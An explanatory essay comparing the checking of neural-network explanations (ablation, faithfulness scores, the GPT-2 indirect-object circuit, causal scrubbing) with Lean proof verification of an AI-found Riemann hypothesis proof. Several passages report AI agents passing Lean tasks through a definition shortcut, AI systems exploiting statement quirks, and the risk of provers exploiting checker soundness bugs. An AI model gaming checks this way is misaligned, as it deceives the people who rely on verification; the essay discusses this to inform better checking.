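# Why explanations of neural networks have no equivalent of a proof checker

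## What it would mean to check an explanation of a neural network

Interpretability researchers study the numbers that a trained neural network computes between its input and its output, and try to describe in terms a person can follow what the network's parts are doing. This work is often called mechanistic interpretability. An explanation is a claim about how a network, or a part of it, produces some behaviour. It is difficult to tell a correct explanation from one that only sounds right, and the field has no agreed procedure for doing so. Mathematics has proof checkers, programs that read a fully written-out proof and accept it only if every step follows from the rules. No such program exists for explanations of neural networks in general, though a few narrow cases come close.

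### Why the weights are not an explanation

A neural network is a long calculation. Software turns the input, such as text, into numbers, which pass through a series of layers made up largely of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, for example one that turns negative values into zero. The weights stay the same for every input, but the values that the neurons and other parts take, called activations, depend on the input.

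Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, whose layers contain attention heads as well as neurons. An attention head carries information from one position in the text to another, while the neurons work on each position separately. Every component adds its result to a running total that later components read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the state of the network at any depth as the encoded input plus the sum of everything the components have added so far. This is convenient for researchers, who can ask what each term of the sum contributes.

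Training starts from random weights and adjusts them, over an enormous number of examples, in whichever direction improves the network's output. Developers design only this process, and in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Anyone who has the network's file can read every weight, record every activation and recompute the output on any given input. But this does not show how the network will behave on untried inputs, or which of several billion multiplications mattered. For Sharkey and colleagues, understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

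One example is a small transformer that learned to add numbers that wrap round, like the hours on a clock. It used a method based on the Fourier transform, a technique for breaking a signal into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers understood this only afterwards, although they could inspect every weight from the start.

### What researchers produce instead

Sharkey and colleagues divide the work of explaining a neural network into three steps: breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions.

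The simplest kind of explanation is a label for one part of the network. Barez and colleagues imagine a neuron whose activation is large wherever the word "blue" occurs and close to zero elsewhere. If changing that activation by hand also moves the output towards or away from blue things, it is fair to say that the neuron corresponds to blue. Researchers have to choose a unit of analysis, the kind of part their explanation describes, and many now choose the feature, which is a pattern in the activations, usually spread over many neurons, that they take to stand for one concept. Researchers use the word loosely, though. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in the space of activations and nodes of circuits among the things called features, and attributes the confusion to a real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

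A circuit is a subset of the network's components that, according to the explanation, carries out a particular task. For example, the natural continuation of the sequence A B C A B is C. In a small two-layer transformer, one attention head adds information to each position about the item just before it, so the position holding C also contains information about B. A head in the next layer, working at the final B, matches B to that information and raises the probability of C. The explanation consists of those two heads and the connection between them.

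Researchers also train simpler, more readable networks, called replacement networks, to imitate part of the original. A sparse autoencoder represents a set of activations as a combination of a few features and reconstructs the activations from them. A transcoder imitates the calculation that turns a layer's input into its output. Two networks can compute the same output in different ways, so Barez and colleagues warn that a replacement may contain features and circuits that the original does not have.

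### Removing a part to see what changes

The usual way to test an explanation is to interfere with the network. One way to do this is ablation, which means replacing the activations of some components with other values, such as zeros, to see how the output changes.

Suppose a network takes a film review as input and returns a single number, positive for a favourable review and negative for an unfavourable one. It has three components, whose results add up to that number. On a test set of favourable reviews, component A contributes 6 on average, B contributes 3 and C contributes 1, which makes 10. Someone proposes that A and B are the circuit for the task and that C hardly matters. Setting C's output to zero brings the total down to 9. The proposed circuit on its own keeps 9/10 of the original result, and its faithfulness score is 90%. (Some authors say fidelity.)

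Barez and colleagues call this ratio sufficiency. They pair it with necessity, the share of the result that ablating the circuit itself removes. Ablating A and B leaves only C's contribution of 1, so the circuit's necessity is 1 − 1/10, also 90%.

A faithfulness score measures how closely an explanation or a stand-in matches the network on a chosen test, and it depends heavily on the choice of test. Many researchers ablate a component by replacing its value with its average instead of zero. Suppose C adds 1 to every review, good or bad. Its average is then 1, so this kind of ablation changes nothing, and the same circuit in the same network now scores 100%. If C instead contributes −1, the intact network totals 8 and the circuit alone totals 9, giving a score of 112.5%, which is hard to interpret as a degree of faithfulness.

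A component's contribution can also depend on other components. Suppose B takes A's output as one of its inputs, and B's contribution rises from 3 to 7 when A is ablated. The result is then 8 out of 10, so a researcher might conclude that A is responsible for 20% of it, when A supplied 60% in the intact network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite experiments on real networks in which later components partly made up for ablated attention heads, by an amount that varied with the input. They also stress the difference between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. In the film review example, the circuit's 90% score doesn't show whether A responds to words of praise or to length, because the favourable reviews in the test set may happen to be long.

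### Why anyone compares this with mathematics

AI systems now write proofs too long for any person to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The communities around Lean certified it as correct a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Such a verdict depends on Lean's kernel, the small part of the system that does the final check. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) observes that with a proof of this sort, people have to trust only the checker, not the model's reasoning.

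Explaining a large network is a task of comparable size. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team historically aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully by decomposing it into parts, but has shifted over the past year towards work of more immediate use for safety. People could hardly complete such a full account by hand. Some researchers hope that AI systems will do it, much as Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, foresee that leading laboratories may hand over to AI systems the research on making AI behave as intended. If a group of AI agents delivered a million-page account of how a large language model works, it would be as unreadable as the Lean proof, and there would be no kernel to check it.

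### Five questions

How much is missing depends on what one wants from a check. A proof checker supplies several things at once, and they are easier to see apart. One can ask of any checked result, whether a theorem or an explanation:

1. Is the claim precise before the check begins?
2. Is the verdict yes or no?
3. How large is the trusted base?
4. Does acceptance hold whoever or whatever produced the claim?
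5. Does an accepted result stay accepted, so that later work can build on it?

Stating a claim precisely takes little extra work in Lean, because the statement of a theorem is itself code and the kernel checks the proof against exactly that statement. Interpretability has no equivalent convention. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) argues that researchers rarely specify what an interpretation is for, so it is unclear what would make one valid. It separates behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation also match the network's own. "A and B judge the review" could be a claim of either kind. A researcher who hasn't specified which can choose the easier one after seeing the results.

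The kernel rejects the proof if there is one gap anywhere in its 17 million lines, whereas explanations get scores. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. This may be partly because the methods are immature, but there is also a case for judging explanations by degree. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects to one yes-or-no definition because explanations vary in quality and completeness. That seems right, since most of an explanation can be useful in a way that most of a proof is not. But somebody must then decide what score is good enough, and Barez and colleagues concede that such thresholds may have no theoretical basis.

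The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a verdict to mean what readers take it to mean, including code, definitions and test data. Even in mathematics, it includes more than the kernel. In *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, Guu (2026) imagines a library in which "IsPrime" means "prime and greater than 3". The library can contain a correct proof that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 on division by 6. The kernel will accept the proof, but a reader who assumes that "IsPrime" means "prime" will wrongly conclude that the result also covers 2 and 3. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a group of AI agents for which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition. Still, a person can usually read the statement and the definitions it uses, because they are far shorter than the proof. For the film-review circuit, the trusted base also includes the choice of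 test reviews, the value that stands in for C, and the decision to measure an average. If the researcher had worked on a replacement network, the base would include its resemblance to the original too.

The kernel applies the same rules to a proof whether it was written by a human, an agent or both. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) emphasises this. The project runs to 1,945,081 lines, and the paper rejects line-by-line reading as a standard of acceptance. The strength of a faithfulness score as evidence, however, depends more on how it was obtained. If a researcher names A and B in advance and they score 90%, that is decent evidence. The same 90% is much weaker evidence if the researcher tried every subset of components under several kinds of ablation and reported the best result. Barez and colleagues say selective reporting is already common, and an AI agent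 can run through thousands of variants overnight.

Finally, mathematicians who use Lean can build on a large shared library of checked results. Guu stresses that a later version of a library may change a definition, so that a theorem still compiles but no longer means what its users think it means. Even then, the proof against the old version remains a proof. Explanations of networks have been less durable, even for small networks trained on the operations of mathematical groups, a well-understood piece of algebra. Barez and colleagues describe three successive accounts of the algorithm these networks learn. Chughtai and colleagues proposed the first in 2023. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader account that included them.

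With language models, the difficulty begins earlier, with choosing how to divide the model into parts. Hu and colleagues note that the features a sparse autoencoder finds are only one way to divide up the activations. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams mapping the same model reported different results. Someone who wants to build on one team's feature may not find it in another team's map.

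## The Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a machine-written proof checked by a small program

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released the proof that he and Claude had found, as a library of 175,187 Lean files with no accompanying conventional paper. The communities around Lean certified it the next day, before anyone had read it. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard has said that no human yet fully understands it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1 Million Prize* (2026). Mathematicians trust the result because a program checked it. The program is tiny compared with the proof, and a person can follow its method by hand on a small example.

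### Statements as types, proofs as terms

In many programming languages, every expression has a type, such as whole number or text, and the compiler rejects a program that multiplies a number by text. Lean extends this idea to mathematics. A statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. To check a proof, the kernel works out the expression's type and compares it with the theorem's statement. Logicians call this parallel between proofs and programs the Curry–Howard correspondence.

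Two conventions are enough for a first example. A proof of "A and B" is a pair, made up of a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Now take the theorem "if A and B, then B and A". In Lean the following term proves it:

`fun h : A ∧ B => And.intro h.right h.left`

The kernel goes through the term roughly like this:

1. The term starts with `fun h : A ∧ B`, so it is a function, and its input `h` is a proof of "A and B".
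2. `h` is a pair, so its second half, `h.right`, has type B, and its first half, `h.left`, has type A.
3. `And.intro` makes a pair out of two proofs. Here it receives the proof of B first and the proof of A second, so the result has type "B and A".
4. The whole term therefore turns a proof of "A and B" into a proof of "B and A". That is the type the theorem calls for, and the kernel accepts.

If the author had written `h.left h.right` by mistake, the third step would have produced "A and B", the comparison would have failed, and the kernel would have rejected the term. What A and B are about doesn't matter at any step.

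Lean's kernel sometimes has to calculate to check that two expressions are the same. Lean's basic proof that anything equals itself, `rfl`, also proves 2 + 2 = 4, because the kernel unfolds the definitions of 2, 4 and addition until both sides become zero with "the next number after" applied four times. Much of the kernel's code handles this unfolding and the rules for introducing new kinds of object.

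Verifying a long proof takes many such checks. Once a theorem is accepted, later terms can use it by name, as the example used `And.intro`. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Waterloo mathematician Michael Rubinstein counts 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the main theorems in Alpöge's library depend on.

### Why nobody has to trust the prover

People rarely write terms by hand. They use tactics, commands that run a program to build all or part of a term. The tactic `tauto`, for example, searches for proofs of simple logical statements and would find a term for the theorem above. Tactics can be very complicated and may contain mistakes, but a faulty tactic can only produce a faulty term, which the kernel rejects, or no term at all. The same is true of a language model that writes Lean. In the MIT lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026)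 describe the design as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms and consider it a natural fit for mathematics done with AI.

The principle is older than Lean. The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began work in the late 1960s on Automath, one of the first systems for checking proofs by computer. The principle, now called the de Bruijn criterion, requires a proof assistant to produce complete proofs that a small, separate program can check, so that a sceptic can read that program or write another one. Lean's kernel is several thousand lines of C++. A specialist can read that much code, and several have written replacements, including nanoda in Rust and lean4lean in Lean itself. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, counts 36 checkers in a public collection called the Lean Kernel Arena.

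Each additional checker guards against mistakes in the others. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* makes the usual argument that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. This holds at least for accidental errors.

### How the communities checked the proof

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask of any proof presented as checked in Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the certificate from the Lean and Mathlib communities, covers the same four points.

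The first is whether the formal statement is right. Mathlib, Lean's main shared mathematics library, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted. Neither Alpöge nor Claude wrote it. A contributor had added it years earlier "just for fun", according to the note on that change, mathlib's *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series*.

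The second is whether the library compiles. Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof file.

The third is whether the library proves that exact statement or only a similar one. Volunteers wrote a file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and con-leche, then compared this statement with the theorem in Alpöge's library and found them identical.

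The last question is whether the proof is valid. To check this, the communities ran Lean's kernel and several other checkers on the exported file. The export matters because Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation, and a malicious one could interfere with the kernel. An exported proof is plain data, so it can't run anything.

Rubinstein ran his own checks on university servers. He compiled all 175,187 files, listed the axioms (unproved assumptions) behind the main theorems, put every file through the kernel a second time, and ran nanoda on everything the theorems depend on. All four checks finished without errors on 21 November. He also confirmed a shorter version, posted four days later, which has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

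In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland (2026) of MIT reports comparing 8,322 Mathlib files, byte for byte, with the official copies. He did this in case someone had altered a definition inside the library, which would have changed the meaning of the statement without changing its text. His run of nanoda took just under 28 minutes.

Both men ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model had found the proof. The checkers themselves contain no language model, Rubinstein published his scripts, and other people got the same results, so the process is less circular than it sounds.

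### Whether the theorem means what people think

The kernel checks a term against a statement. People have to judge whether the statement captures what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and even this short statement contains a detail that is easy to get wrong.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for some values of s is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … and which mathematicians extend to every complex number except 1. In Mathlib's version, the hypothesis is that for every complex number s, if zeta of s is zero and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Textbooks omit the exclusion of 1 because the function has no value there. In Lean a function must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a value at 1. If that value had been zero and the formal statement had not excluded 1, the statement would have been false for a reason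 unrelated to prime numbers.

A doubtful reader can also check the definition of zeta. The change that introduced the statement included proofs that the function is differentiable everywhere except at 1, and that it equals the infinite sum wherever the real part of s is greater than 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, only one function has both properties, so the reader can skip the technical definition and read these two short statements instead. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the larger project of building this theory in Mathlib, and few new theorems will have had such careful preparation.

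Statements can also be flawed in cruder ways. In a discussion among Lean users, Jason Rute (2025) warned of AI systems that exploit quirks to make a proof look believable, for instance by placing inconsistent variables before the theorem. Suppose a file assumes a whole number n that is both below 3 and above 5. No such number exists, so anything follows from the assumption, including the Riemann hypothesis. The kernel will correctly accept the proof. Rute thought this was rare so far.

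A correct formal proof doesn't show that an accompanying English text is correct, either. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a paper and a Lean proof. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the paper and the Lean proof do not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Lean checked only the code, so readers who believed it had checked the paper were mistaken.

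Axioms are easier to inspect. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that anyone can add an axiom to a Lean project, even a false one. Somebody could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. But a single command lists every axiom a theorem uses, and for Alpöge's main theorems it printed only Lean's three standard ones. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as they do with 1/2 and 2/4. Most of Mathlib depends on the same three.

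### A false proof that two checkers accepted

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. The serious kind is a soundness bug, which lets it accept a proof of something false. A single soundness bug is enough to prove any statement, because Lean's rules allow every statement to be proved from a false one.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture says that repeatedly halving any positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof. Nanoda also accepted it, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*.

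The error was in how the kernel handled certain types that refer to themselves inside another type, as when a tree is defined as a node with a list of smaller trees. In some of these definitions, the kernel failed to check a parameter that plays no part in the data. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" and reported it. The developers had a fix ready within an hour, according to their account, which the forum user skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They released a corrected version the same day.

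The release notes of Lean (2026) explain that Nanoda had a different bug instead, since repaired, and that Kumar had built his term to exploit both bugs. This weakens the usual case for a second checker, which assumes that flawed proofs turn up by accident. If two checkers with unrelated faults each wrongly accept one flawed proof in a thousand, both will accept only one in a million, but someone looking for a proof that passes both needs to find only one.

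Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says that Alpöge's proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs. Kumar had shown a few months earlier that this could happen with two of them. AI models have also become good at finding such bugs. With help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Patrick Hulin had found another soundness bug, which the developers fixed on 22 July. Lean's notes on that release (2026) say that the bug did not affect the recommended way of checking untrusted proofs. Breitner, who works on Lean, writes that some people began to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof, but that he hasn't yet seen an agent try this without being asked.

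His answer was con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. He had only just finished it when Alpöge's proof appeared. The communities used con-leche along with con-ron, a second checker of this kind. The guarantee assumes that set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics, is sound. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since Gödel showed that a consistent system of such strength can't prove its own consistency. Users still have to trust the compiler, the hardware, and whatever program checked the proof about con-leche.

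Software around the kernel can also mislead people. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows a nonsensical proof next to the check marks that normally indicate success. The fault was in a function for cutting up text, not in the kernel, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile Alpöge's files. Successful compilation alone would therefore have been weaker evidence than it looked. Nanoda is a separate program, written in another language, and doesn't use that function. Since so many separate checks agree, it is hard to see how an error could have survived in the Riemann case.

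### Knowledge from a prover nobody understands

The philosophers Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey argued in 2024 that people could know the Riemann hypothesis is true even if the proof came from a machine they don't understand and was too long for them to read, provided that a suitable proof checker had verified it.

Their argument starts from older computer proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a program that worked through well over a thousand cases. The program carried out steps a person could have done, only faster, and mathematicians could understand why its method was sound. A neural network may be right nearly always, but nobody can point to the reasoning that makes its next answer correct, so trust in it rests mainly on its record. A proof checker is like the 1976 program, in that mathematicians can understand why its method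 is sound. If it accepts the network's proof, we can believe the theorem because every step follows from the rules, no matter how the network found the steps.

Hardly anybody has read the kernel's code, and nobody has repeated its work on 17 million lines by hand, so most people are relying on computers and on the honesty of those who ran them. But they rely on others for conventional proofs as well. When Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that greengrocers stack oranges as densely as possible, twelve referees spent four years on it and declared themselves 99% sure, as the Spanish site Xataka recounts in *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta*. Hales then started a project to have a computer check the proof, which took until 2014. The July bug is an awkward case for the argument because it shows that experts can misjudge a program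 whose code they can all read. Still, they found the faulty rule and corrected it, whereas nobody can correct a wrong belief in a language model so directly.

A harder limit is that the argument concerns knowing that something is true, which is less than understanding why. Rubinstein is writing a guide to the proof with help from three AI systems. The second version is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others, none of which it proves outright. Maynard called it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. For mathematicians, this is a disappointment that further work may remedy. It would be more serious in interpretability, where people want an explanation of a network in order to understand it. A certificate for a million-page explanation would show that the explanation was true, but people would still have to find out what it meant.

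### The same arrangement for software

Machine-written proofs can also be checked outside pure mathematics. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after patching bugs. This work used to be very slow. Experts needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system.

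The arrangement requires a specification, a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. For one library that supports RISC-V computer chips, the proofs show that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They cover programs that do one thing at a time, and do not establish whether those programs compute anything useful. A memory error can be defined exactly, but there is no such definition yet of what it means for a circuit in a neural network to judge whether a review is favourable. Researchers have, however, proved exact statements about the accuracy of some very small networks.

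### Lean and the five questions

Lean provides precision more completely than it provides the other four things one might want from a check. An author can still state the wrong claim precisely, as with "IsPrime", and then people have to notice the mistake.

The checker either accepts the proof or rejects it, unless it runs out of time or memory first. In that case the theorem stays unproved.

The trusted base includes the checker, the axioms, the definitions behind the statement, the compiler and the hardware. It is larger than the kernel, but it doesn't grow with the proof, so a reader of the 17-million-line version has to trust the same things as a reader of the 76,000-line version. Using several checkers reduces how much either reader has to trust.

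Acceptance doesn't depend on who or what produced the proof, except that a prover that searches for bugs in the checker is more dangerous than one that makes honest mistakes, as Kumar's false disproof showed. This hardly mattered when humans wrote the proofs, but when AI systems write them, it is a good reason to use checkers that have been proved correct, like con-leche.

Accepted results also last, and later work can build on them directly. Mathematicians have proved many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". In Lean, such a theorem is a function that takes a proof of the hypothesis as input. Anyone can now supply Alpöge's proof, and the kernel will accept the conclusion without the "if". They can also supply the shorter version without changing anything that depends on the theorem.

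## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, an explanation whose score depends on the test

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by today's standards, with 124 million weights and 144 attention heads across twelve layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed a circuit to explain how the model completes one kind of English sentence, and gave it a faithfulness score of 87%. By 2024 it was the most studied circuit in any language model, according to Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. They tested the same circuit in the same model and got scores from below zero to above 100%, depending on seemingly minor details of the test.

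### How GPT-2 small chooses a name

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues generated test sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also uses the task, partly because its one-word answers are easy to mark.

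A person could solve it by listing the names so far, crossing out any name that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-2 small does roughly this, using 26 attention heads that they sort into seven classes. A head working at one position in the text gives most of its weight to a few earlier positions (it "attends" to them) and copies information from there. In the example, the main steps are these:

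1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John". They record that the name has occurred before, and where.
2. At the final word, "to", four S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and pick up that record. (S stands for the subject, John.) Their output makes the heads in the next step attend less to "John".
3. Also at "to", three name mover heads attend to the names in the sentence, now mostly to "Mary", and copy what they find to the output.

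The other four classes have supporting roles. Induction heads do the same job as the duplicate token heads by a different route, using information that previous token heads have placed at the token just after the first "John". Two negative name mover heads make the correct name less likely, perhaps because less confident predictions are penalized less in training when they are wrong. Eight backup name mover heads take over if the regular ones fail. The researchers found these when they ablated all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any. They expected the circuit to stop working, but its performance fell by only 5%.

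Some of the evidence for these roles comes from the model's weights rather than from ablation. Wang and colleagues used the weights to calculate what a name mover head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words in the output more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues also used the explanation to predict a failure. If the model relies on which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted "Mary had a good day" before the mention of John's gift, and GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from less than 1%. An extra sentence about John did not have this effect. The prediction could easily have failed, so this is good evidence that the model uses repetition. It is weaker evidence for the explanation's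 claims about particular heads because, as they concede, someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

### How the circuit scored 87%

A language model computes a number called a logit for every word in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable word. The logit difference is the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size in a single sentence makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

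To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside it. They replaced each activation with its average over sentences of the same form but with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These sentences have no single right answer. The averages therefore keep the grammar, and the fact that a name should come next, but contain nothing about which name to choose. The faithfulness score is then

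faithfulness = 100% × (average logit difference of the circuit) ÷ (average logit difference of the full model).

The full model averaged 3.56 and the circuit averaged 0.46 less, or 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's average. These averages come from sampled sentences, unlike the bounds that formal verifiers can prove for some circuits.

The explanation doesn't cover what the model's neurons do. Wang and colleagues didn't ablate any neurons in this test, so "the circuit" means 26 heads plus every neuron in GPT-2 small. When they removed all the neurons after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

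An explanation can also score highly while leaving out part of the mechanism. If a network contains two identical circuits and either is enough to do the task, a researcher who finds only one will measure perfect faithfulness. Something similar happened in GPT-2 small. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative heads, scored within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed.

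Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two still performed alike. They did when the heads were chosen at random or removed a whole class at a time. The 26 heads have 67 million possible subsets, too many to try, so the researchers also wrote a search for the worst ones. The search found sets whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, almost as much as the intact model's whole logit difference. The researchers say that their circuit fails the hardest tests.

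### The same circuit under other tests

Miller and colleagues list six choices that anyone who tests a circuit has to make, including what to ablate, what to replace it with, and which positions in the text to ablate. They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same choices. Then they changed the test of the GPT-2 circuit one choice at a time.

| Choice | Original test | Alternative | Effect on the score |
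|---|---|---|---|
| What to ablate | Whole heads | Single connections between heads | Much higher |
| Replacement value | Average over many three-name sentences | Activation from one three-name sentence | Lower |
| Positions | Those the circuit specifies | Every position | Lower |
| Sentences behind each average | About seven per template | More | Higher |
| Order of calculation | Average first, then divide | Divide for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

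The circuit scores above 100% when it prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does, and below zero when it prefers the wrong name. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections, so the version of the test with single connections and specified positions is the closest to their claim. Its median score was well over 100%.

The choice in the last row of the table, whether to average or divide first, can change the score considerably. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Averaging first gives 2.25 ÷ 2.5, or 90%. Dividing first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%. When the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits, their difference is close to zero, and dividing by it can produce an enormous percentage. Miller and colleagues found individual sentences with scores in the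 tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average, but not on many single sentences.

Miller and colleagues argue that no single ablation method is the correct one. Their example is a tiny transformer that was compiled from a short program instead of trained, so its workings were known. At each position, it outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its heads requires the position of each character, which it gets through a connection from the input. Positions are the same in every text, so replacing the signal on that connection with the signal from another text changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. But if a researcher replaces the signal with zeros, the position is lost and the network fails. The list of necessary parts therefore depends on the ablation even when the network's workings are known.

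An earlier study scored three automatic methods for finding circuits against the list produced by replacing signals with zeros, and none scored perfectly. The methods instead replaced signals with ones from other texts. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the list produced by that kind of ablation, all three matched it exactly.

The circuit's score in GPT-2 small also depends on the test. Replacing activations outside the circuit with zeros removes even the information that a name should come next, so to pass, the circuit must include the components that supply it. Replacing them with averages keeps that information, so the test covers only the choice between two names. Researchers who use the published circuit as an answer key also adopt its use of averages. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that a language model can also recite the circuit from memory.

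Claims about a single head need similar care. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) concludes from examples in GPT-2 small that neither a drop in performance after removing a head nor the lack of one proves anything by itself. The researcher must check that the code removes what it should, use a measure that still has room to fall, and compare the head with similar heads on data not used to choose it.

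### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far show whether the 26 heads are enough for the task, but not whether each head does what Wang and colleagues say it does. *Causal Scrubbing* describes a stricter method that tests both. The method comes from Redwood Research, as does most of the work on the GPT-2 circuit.

In causal scrubbing, the researcher writes the explanation as a diagram of simple steps and states which part of the network carries out each step. Each such statement implies that certain activations are interchangeable. For example, if the S-inhibition heads carry only the position of the repeated name, then their activations on a sentence about Mary and John can be replaced with their activations on a sentence about Scott and Jeremy that has the repeated name in the same position. If a part is supposed to be irrelevant, its activation can come from any sentence. Causal scrubbing makes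 all the swaps that the explanation allows, working back from the output to the input, and then measures how well the model performs.

The claim in this example should score lower, because Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads carry the repeated name as well as its position, although the position matters more. An ordinary faithfulness test would miss the error because it doesn't change the heads inside the circuit.

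Causal scrubbing also forces researchers to be precise before the test begins, which is an advance on a label like "name mover". But they still choose the sentences, how to divide the network into parts, the measure of performance and the score that counts as good enough. Redwood Research says the method can't eliminate every wrong explanation. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) discusses an example in which part of a network computes 1/x but is described as holding x. Any two inputs with the same x also have the same 1/x, so the permitted swaps change nothing, and both the true and the false description get a perfect score. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, describes causal scrubbing as the most permissive of three formal tests.

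Even so, the test is hard to pass and takes a lot of computation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) points out that the number of paths through a network grows exponentially with its depth, which makes the method impractical for complicated explanations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained with most of their weights at zero to make their circuits easier to read. Even these circuits did not fully pass, and the researchers went back to replacing activations with averages. They argue that this is much more likely to make a circuit look worse than better. That may be true of their models, but the scores above 100% in GPT-2 small are a reason not to assume it in general.

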